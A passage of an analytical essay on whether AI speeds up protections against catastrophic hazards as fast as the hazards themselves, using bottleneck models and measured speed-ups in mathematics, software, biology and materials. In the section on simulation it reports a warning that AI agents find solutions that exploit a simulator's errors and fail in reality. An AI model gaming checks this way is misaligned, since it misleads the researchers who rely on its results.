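Few protections remove a danger completely. Suppose the protection removes 90% of the hazard, and something unrelated ends the remaining danger in year 80, with or without AI. Without AI, the world faces an annual risk of 1% for ten years and 0.1% for the next fifty, for a total risk of 13.9%. If AI brings the hazard forward to year 2, people also live with the remaining danger for longer, so the protection has to arrive early enough to offset that added risk.

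| Share of the hazard that the protection removes | Break-even speed-up against a tenfold faster hazard |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 70% | 7 |
| 17% | None is enough |

In the last row, even a protection that was ready when the hazard arrived would leave the risk higher than it would have been without AI. With these dates, a break-even speed-up exists only if the protection removes at least 64% of the hazard.

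The two lower figures roughly match real forecasts. Clancy used answers from a forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, assuming no transformative AI. The subject experts' answers imply that this chance falls by nearly 70%, from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century. The answers of the superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, imply a fall of about 17%, from 0.06% to 0.05%. Clancy can't tell how much of either decline the forecasters attribute to better protection. The superforecasters also start from a much lower risk, so if they are right, weak protection matters less in absolute terms.

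Protection can also build up gradually instead of arriving on one date. Gan models AI safety research as a growing stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−S). A month of research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Halving the hazard would take 2.9 months even if a developer gave all its computing power to safety.

In Gan's scenario, the danger of merely having the most advanced model, without any protection, is about 57 times the limit that a regulator might set. The developer must halve that danger nearly six times to get below the limit, which takes at least 17.2 months regardless of the order in which it does the work. At full speed, the takeoff lasts only 18 months, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.005 to 1.2 per month, and at the higher rate a catastrophe within a single month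 is more likely than not.

These numbers depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the 8.3% so that a twelve-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which are both judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no policy could meet the limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

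### When only the order counts

Now suppose the danger is a transition risk, and introducing the technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe if the protection isn't ready and none if it is. The length of the unprotected period no longer matters, because a protection that comes even a day late does nothing to reduce the risk.

If the hazard is due in year 20 and the protection in year 30, the risk is 10%. Speeding up both tenfold leaves the risk at 10%, because the hazard still arrives first. For the protection to arrive first, it must speed up more than P/H = 30/20 = 1.5 times as much as the hazard. If the hazard speeds up 10 times, the protection must therefore speed up more than 15 times.

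Uneven acceleration can also cause a hazard to arrive before a protection that would otherwise have come first. If the protection had been due in year 15 and the hazard in year 20, a tenfold speed-up would bring the hazard forward to year 2. The protection would then need a speed-up of at least 7.5 to arrive in time. A speed-up of 2.5, enough to break even in the original model, would bring it forward only to year 6, four years too late.

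Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives two historical examples of technologies that might have been better invented in a different order. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. If nuclear weapons had come after space rockets, some people might already have lived off the planet, and a nuclear war would have been less likely to end humanity. In the first example, inventing vaccines earlier wouldn't have been enough, because somebody would still have had to vaccinate the people of the Americas before the disease reached them.

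Sandberg argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently, so their order is largely a matter of chance. Others depend on a particular earlier one, as telescopes depended on clear glass. A protection that requires knowledge of the hazard, such as a vaccine made from a particular virus, can't come before the hazard, however fast research moves.

### Several hazards at once

When the world faces several independent hazards, their risks add up, and an average speed-up can be misleading. Suppose two hazards would each arrive in year 20 without AI, and the protection against each would arrive in year 30. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is then 18%. If both hazards and both protections arrive ten times faster, that chance drops to 2%. If the hazards still arrive ten times faster, but one protection speeds up 19 times and the other not at all, the protections' average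 speed-up is still ten. The first protection now arrives before its hazard, but the second leaves the world exposed for 28 years, and the total risk is 24%.

The main objection to relying on faster defences is that they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this "a very strong requirement" and is therefore pessimistic about combining light regulation with accelerated defensive technology, though it allows that the approach might avoid some of the risks.

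The requirement is weaker if one protection covers many hazards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which reduces the danger from every relevant biological experiment by the same proportion, however many are under way. By contrast, each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Speeding up a shared protection shortens several unprotected periods at once, and delaying it lengthens them all.

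Advanced AI may be such a protection as well as a hazard, which complicates decisions to slow it down. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that an extra year of delay might still be worthwhile, because AI probably carries the largest one-off risk of any technology and the time would allow more safety research. But the paper predicts that each further year of that research would achieve less. Eventually, another year of delay would reduce the risk from AI by less than it increased the risk of somebody developing a different dangerous technology first, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

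## What limits how much AI can speed up a field

The examples so far have used invented speed-up factors. A real field's factor depends largely on the steps that AI leaves as slow as before. For example, a project might need six months of work at a computer, followed by four months of laboratory work that AI can't speed up. If AI made the computer work instantaneous, the project would still take four months instead of ten, so AI could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

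In general, let f be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k the factor by which it does so. That share now takes f/k of the original time, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up of the whole = 1/(1 − f + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
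| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The three fields in the table differ little with weak AI, but with very strong AI the fastest moves twenty times as fast as the slowest. Better AI therefore makes acceleration more uneven, even if it helps every field with the same kinds of task.

The slow step soon becomes the one most worth improving, as it does when deploying a protection. Once the computer work in the first row is ten times faster, doubling the AI's speed would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.17 to 2.33, whereas halving the laboratory time would raise it to 3.85.

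The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the project still needs the same amount of each. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is about the second assumption.

### Physical work and the cost of checking

Physical work takes up 38–41% of research hours in agronomy, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, but only about 4% in most fields and almost none in statistics, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study by the AI company Anthropic.

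Designing a small protein that binds to a chosen target used to take months of computation and screening. Machine-learning models have cut this to days or weeks, but Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. If design once took twelve weeks and testing took four, even instant design would make the whole process only four times faster.

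A second limit is the work needed to check AI's answers. AI can now propose millions of new crystal structures, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that to verify them, researchers must run calculations that take a lot of computing power, then make and measure the materials. Checking is much less of a problem in mathematics, because a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step, can verify a formally written proof with little effort.

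Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect that as hypotheses become very easy to produce, the backlog will move to laboratory testing. This may have begun. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent checking AI output.

When a computer can easily check a field's answers, the AI itself also gets better at the work. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an automatic score rewards the good ones.

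### Waiting and missing data

Some steps take a fixed time regardless of how many people work on them. A trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, whether it has a hundred patients or ten thousand. Researchers can run many trials side by side, but not if each depends on the result of the last. The minimum time is then the number of successive rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Extra laboratories can make each round more informative but not shorter. Software testing rarely has this problem, since a developer can run thousands of tests at once and read the results within minutes.

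AI could even make clinical trials take longer. Many already stop early or run late because they cannot find enough volunteers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI finds treatments tailored to ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

Measuring research in hours of work makes waiting time easy to miss. A technician may spend one hour preparing a cell culture that then grows for two weeks. This step takes very little of the project's labour but may last longer than any other.

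Missing data also limits how much AI can speed up a field, because reasoning cannot fully replace measurements that nobody has made. AI can search hospitals' huge collections of patient records for promising treatments, but those records show what happened under past conditions, and they show correlations rather than causes. If doctors mostly gave a drug to their sickest patients, for instance, it may look harmful even if it helped. Protein-structure prediction had much better data. Laboratories had spent decades working out protein structures and depositing them in a public archive, which held well over 100,000 by the time Google DeepMind used it to train its prediction system, AlphaFold.

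### Equipment, money and legal approval

Particle physicists may have to test many good ideas on one accelerator. Facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider take years to build and are expensive to run, so if AI produced many more theories, the main effect would be a longer wait to test them. Materials scientists may also need rare elements that only a few countries supply.

Research costs can fall or rise as technology improves. Sequencing a human genome has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, which removed a major limit on genetics. But the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computers and faster screening. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion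 per new drug. They name clinical trials as a major cause of the rise, and an AI that only proposes more molecules doesn't make trials cheaper.

The last limit is legal approval. A drug developer needs permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it, but a statistician can publish a new method without asking anybody. The difference is especially large between protections and hazards, because a vaccine maker has to show that its vaccine is safe and effective, while somebody building a weapon in secret does not have to show anything.

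### Anthropic's study of scientists

The most detailed attempt to quantify such limits for each field is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff et al., 5 November 2026). It combines records of how scientists use Claude, the company's AI model, with a survey of 528 scientists and an economic model.

The records cover 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, with 128,914 in the general version of Claude and 78,135 in Claude Code, a version for programming. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes the method. To protect privacy, one AI classifier picked out the sessions that involved scientific research, a second assigned each to a field and a task, and the researchers kept only these labels. The labels came from SciNet, a dataset that divides science into 34 fields and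 7,262 tasks and estimates how long researchers spend on each.

The classifier identified the correct field for 83% of 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, and the correct task for 69%. When the team kept only the sessions classified with high confidence, the main correlations changed by at most 0.04. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the figure for any single task.

Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine had fewer sessions than their numbers of researchers would suggest. Use also differed by type of work:

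| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The scientists in the survey used AI least for the work they ranked as most important to research results, with ideas first and data gathering second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists several explanations from Anthropic: gathering data is often physical, some scientists prefer to have their own ideas, and a session about something else may include ideas that the classifier didn't count. Most respondents already used AI and worked in the life and health sciences, so they don't represent scientists in general.

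Anthropic also rated how well AI could do each task, by having a language model compare tasks in pairs and calculating chess-style ratings from the results. Tasks in the top fifth made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used AI for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks. The ratings correlated at 0.78 with how well a task suits reinforcement learning and at −0.57 with how physical it is. This fits the idea that AI gets better at tasks whose results are easy to check. However, a language model produced most of the study's key measures, and its judgments may reflect the assumptions of the people who trained it.

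### From hours saved to research output

The economic model starts with the share of work that AI could take over. Survey respondents rated how much of each task AI could do on a five-step scale from none to full automation, and the economists converted these ratings into 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the task's human hours. By this estimate, today's AI could take over between 27% and 52% of research hours if everyone adopted it, with a median of 38%.

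The economists assume that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to do one hour of human work. Work that costs $95 when a researcher does it therefore costs $6 with AI, about 16 times less. The research budget stays the same, so the savings pay for more research.

These are the resulting multiples of today's research output, as 新智元 and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) report them:

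| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 | Almost 8 | 15–16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 | 7 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

All of these numbers come from a model, and nobody has observed such gains. Radar Digital adds that the simulations don't fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Counting hours of labour also leaves out the two weeks in which a culture grows unattended. But the last column assumes that people still do all the physical work, which would be too pessimistic if robots took over some of it.

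The arts' multiple is only 1.35 with today's AI, because much of the work is interpretation, which is hard to train AI to do. But the arts involve little physical work, so with full automation they reach 15–16 as well. AI's difficulty with interpretation disappears as it improves, but chemistry's physical limit remains.

The price of AI, not its speed, sets the ceiling near 16. Halving that price would double the ceiling. Chemistry would gain much less, because cheaper AI doesn't reduce the hourly cost of lab work.

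### Why three to four exceeds the simple ceiling

If f is the share of the work that AI takes over and k is 15.8 (95 divided by 6), the bottleneck formula comes close to the model's results for today's AI. It gives a speedup of 1.34 for a field where AI takes over 27% of the work and 1.95 for one where it takes over 52%, while the model gives 1.35 for the arts and 2.02 for statistics. With full automation, the formula gives lower speedups than the model. For a field with 40% physical work, the formula gives only 2.3 and can never exceed 2.5, but the model gives 3–4 for laboratory fields. For a field with 4% physical work, the formula gives about 10 and the model gives 15–16.

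The likely explanation is that laboratories substitute thinking for bench work, whereas the formula assumes that every discovery needs as much bench work as before. A laboratory that can afford far more thinking may choose its experiments better and learn more from each, so that it needs fewer of them. Suppose it buys 2.2 times as much thinking per discovery and needs 45% less bench work. If a discovery used to cost 1, it now costs 0.30, of which 0.22 is bench work and 0.08 is thinking, so the same budget pays for 3.3 times as many discoveries. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5, where zero means that thinking can't replace bench work at all.

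In the earlier example, the hazard arrives in year 20 and the protection in year 30. If the hazard comes from a computational field and arrives 16 times sooner, the protection must arrive about 2.7 times sooner to break even. A speed-up of 3 to 4 times would be enough, but 2.3 times would not. Whether a laboratory science can keep up may therefore depend on how far thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well.

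### Can the physical limits loosen?

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He accepts that experiments take time, that data may be missing and that laws slow things down, but he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits.

Amodei mainly argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that many of them could have come much earlier. CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes, comes from a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about parts of that system since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An AI that noticed such possibilities sooner would save decades without speeding up any experiments. Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely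 work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

For a field where physical work takes 40% of the time to move ten times faster, as he forecasts, the bottleneck formula implies that the physical work must become at least four times faster, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who imagined the compressed century in their paper, also think that better-chosen experiments, simulation and robots could ease the physical limits. A robot working all 168 hours of the week puts in 4.2 times as many hours as a technician working 40. That alone would provide the fourfold speedup where hands-on work takes up the time, but not where researchers are waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover.

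Simulation could help more in some fields than in others. Physicists already use it to detect gravitational waves, and chemists use it to predict which battery materials will be stable. Tomašev and colleagues warn that simulations are often crude, and that AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's errors and fail in reality. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas before real experiments, not to replace the experiments. Filtering out nine candidates in ten saves much laboratory work, but testing the tenth still takes as long as it did before.

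The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations adopt new technology at their own pace, often over decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and ways of working to suit electric motors. Validation also slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms.

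Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and approval can move much faster than usual when governments treat them as urgent. But the design took almost none of those eleven months, so a better designer could have saved almost no time.

Both positions could be right, because Amodei's prediction is mainly about discovery and the electricity example is about adoption.

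## Measured speed-ups in software, mathematics, biology and materials

Whether AI has sped up a field depends on what researchers measure. They can measure the time saved on a task such as writing a program, the monthly output of a person or team, or the number of finished discoveries and products. The gains usually get smaller from each measure to the next. The last measure matters most for catastrophic risk, because people remain unprotected until a finished protection is in use.

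### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In mathematics a proof is the finished discovery, and in autumn 2026 AI produced proofs that people had sought for decades. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 by 20 grid, each formula has more than two billion billion terms. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), reports that the proofs show the permanent has no such shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs eventually outgrows every fixed power of the grid's size.

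A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n grids by the school method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had spent decades looking for the lowest possible exponent. Between 1990 and 2024 they lowered the record from 2.3755 to 2.3713. The AI-written method lowered it by a further 0.12, about thirty times as much as in those 34 years. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) explains that the same work rules out anything lower, which ends the search. A lower exponent saves time only on very large grids, so the discovery may not speed up any real program soon.

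A year earlier, AI had mostly been saving mathematicians time. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) described a model that could outline a proof in minutes when a mathematician might have needed days or weeks. In one example, two researchers were stuck on the last step of an old Paul Erdős problem, and GPT-5 supplied the missing idea. While GPT-5 was current, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that AI could solve only 1–2% of open problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder.

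Mathematicians also no longer have to wait years for someone to confirm a long proof. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and were still only 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a form that software could check, which took until 2014. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a widely used proof checker, so anyone could confirm the logic almost at once.

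A proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the statement, which takes much less time than refereeing a whole proof. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

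This evidence doesn't give a speed-up factor for mathematics as a whole, because nobody knows when people would have found these proofs unaided, and AI companies announce successes but rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. Still, the speed-up on some problems must be very large, and no later stage of the work in mathematics offsets it.

### Software

Software has the best measurements, because programming tools record almost everything programmers do. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a commit, then proposes one or more commits in a pull request, which colleagues review before adding the changes to the main program. From time to time, the team packages the program as a release for users.

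*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. They did it in ten months, and the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

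AI may not have caused all of that 109% increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after the developer began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant, but both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, but AI use was not randomly assigned, and they may have used it so much partly because they were already producing more.

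People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that colleagues had to undo didn't rise either, but this is only partly reassuring because people were checking less. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. If they miss the same kinds of fault as the AI that wrote the code, those faults may not show up until later.

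The gain also varied with the age of the code. AI use raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the newer projects' more modern programming tools could explain part of the difference. The smaller gain in older projects is a reason to doubt that AI will quickly repair the old software behind banks or power grids.

The company's records stop at pull requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, AI agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the increases were:

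| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to only a 30% increase in releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, quickly in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The share of new apps that hardly anyone uses has gone up. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps are worse or whether users need time to find them, and they had no data on the software that companies write for themselves.

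The results from the company and from GitHub are compatible. Both show large gains at the pull-request stage, and only the GitHub study covers what happens after it.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human work, which means that neither easily replaces the other. As an illustration, if code and human work counted equally towards a release, 2.8 times as much code with no extra human work would yield 24% more releases at this elasticity. An unlimited supply of code would yield only 26% more.

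The same elasticity of 0.25 can be applied to laboratory science. The earlier example of a field with 40% physical work assumed an elasticity of about 0.5 between thinking and bench work, which gave 3.3 times as many discoveries. At 0.25 the multiple falls to 2.7, almost exactly the speed-up needed to break even against a hazard that comes 16 times sooner, which leaves no margin. The 0.25 figure is the first good measurement from any field, but it comes from software teams, and laboratories may be more or less flexible.

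### Medicine and laboratory biology

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has come further than most drugs that AI helped to design. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. Finding a candidate molecule took about 18 months, ending in early 2021. Results from a trial of 71 patients were published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. On 9 September 2026 the first patient received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026).

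Testing will then have taken about nine years and design one and a half. If design would have taken three times as long without AI, AI will have shortened the process from 13.5 years to 10.5, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Instantaneous design would have saved only another 18 months. This estimate covers a single drug, which may still fail. AI might also speed up the development of later drugs by making more of them succeed.

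Early laboratory research has no such long trials, and AI can save a great deal of time there. In one case from OpenAI's 2025 collection, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz and his colleagues had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. GPT-5 found the likely mechanism within minutes from an unpublished chart and proposed an experiment that confirmed it. OpenAI chose examples that had gone well and says they are not a systematic sample.

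James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues built a "virtual lab", in which several AI agents with different specialities plan a project together. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson and colleagues, 2025), the agents designed 92 small antibody fragments against the Covid virus. The agents took over much of the planning, but people still made and tested the fragments in a laboratory. Two of the fragments bound better to recent variants.

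Robots can do some laboratory experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of making one test protein fell by 40%.

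This task suited automation unusually well because every experiment consisted of mixing liquids and measuring the result. Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. These laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers. None of these projects ran the same research without AI for comparison, so they don't give a speed-up factor for biology.

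### Materials

AI has predicted far more new materials than laboratories have made. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 381,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures, about one for every 500 on the shorter list. In 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

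The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was meant to make the compounds faster. It mixed and heated powders day and night, using AI to choose recipes and interpret the results. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) soon disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new material. The main problem was that the predictions did not account for disorder. The predicted crystals had each kind of atom in its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered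 compounds that were already known. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, granted that people could analyse the samples better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

A similar problem came up in 2025. Microsoft researchers used their MatterGen system to generate materials with a chosen resistance to compression, and had one of them made. Its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound matched one reported decades earlier, which was in MatterGen's training data. MatterGen had still been useful for finding a material with roughly the right property, but the material was not new.

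The most impressive figure for materials research turned out to be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents when they had AI. It appeared to measure output and finished products in a randomised rollout, which is evidence that other fields lack. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

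The case for a speed-up in materials science is strongest for predicting materials and weakest for producing finished ones. Experts disagreed for months about what a robot had made, even though they had the sample and its measurements, whereas a proof checker can determine within minutes whether a mathematical result is right.

### Comparisons across the sciences

AI can also replace other methods of analysing data, and here too its advantage varies by field. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 published comparisons between AI and an older method on the same task. AI was both better and cheaper in 38.3% of the comparisons in Earth and space sciences, but in only 8.0% of those in the life sciences. In engineering, AI was both worse and more expensive in 39% of comparisons.

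The gains from AI depend heavily on the method it replaced. Where AI replaced a detailed simulation, such as a conventional weather model, it cut the computing needed by a factor of about 600 on average. Where it replaced ordinary statistics, it usually gave better answers but needed about ten times as much computing. The life sciences mostly use statistics, which accounts for much of their low score. Fields with similar older methods can still differ. Physics-based modelling has almost the same mix of older methods as Earth and space science, yet AI gave better results with less computing in only 21.7% of physics-based modelling cases. The comparisons end in early 2025 and measure accuracy and computing use rather than the speed of discovery.

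Surveys cover more kinds of work but rely on scientists' own estimates. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI, most of which they spent on more research. In a 40-hour week, this would make the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But Mihai Codreanu told Hall that, among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) says that people in the health and life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking, because checking a biological prediction often means doing the experiment.

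*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives a much higher figure. Its 251 respondents estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. Over a 40-hour week, that would save 19 hours. But 1.9 is an average over eight kinds of research work, and scientists don't spend equal time on each. Respondents thought that coding would take 2.83 times as long without AI and managing research only 1.35 times (智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026).

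The respondents had also applied for extra access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts their estimates, arguing that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. A 2025 experiment supports him, in which the research organisation METR let experienced programmers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed.

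Liao and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Almost all (98%) expected AI to bring it sooner. In mathematics and statistics, 31% thought it would take less than three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. This order fits the limits that physical work places on each field, but as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) stresses, these are expectations, not observations. Scientists also still direct most of the work. Requests for AI to carry out a whole research project made up only 0.4% of their messages.

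### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. The scientists were recruited through online panels and may use AI more often than most scientists do, so the percentages for all scientists could be lower.

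If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and AI raises the number of promising ideas from ten a year to fifteen, the laboratory will still test ten a year, and after four years twenty ideas will be untested. It will make more discoveries only if it chooses better ideas to test. If AI's advice raised the share of tested ideas that are right from one in ten to one in five, discoveries would double even though no experiment ran faster.

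Nobody has yet measured whether this happens. Codreanu told Gamble that his study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth testing. He is optimistic that AI could help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Ranking them would still take judgement, because it would mean weighing an easy test of a minor idea against an expensive test of an important one. Better ranking would also leave other shortages in place. In the OpenAI survey, 52% of scientists said lack of time or staff limited their work, and 44% said lack of money did.

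A growing backlog delays a new vaccine much more than it delays malicious software, which its author can test on a computer.

### Narrower topics

AI may also change which questions scientists study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers whose authors had used AI, and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations.

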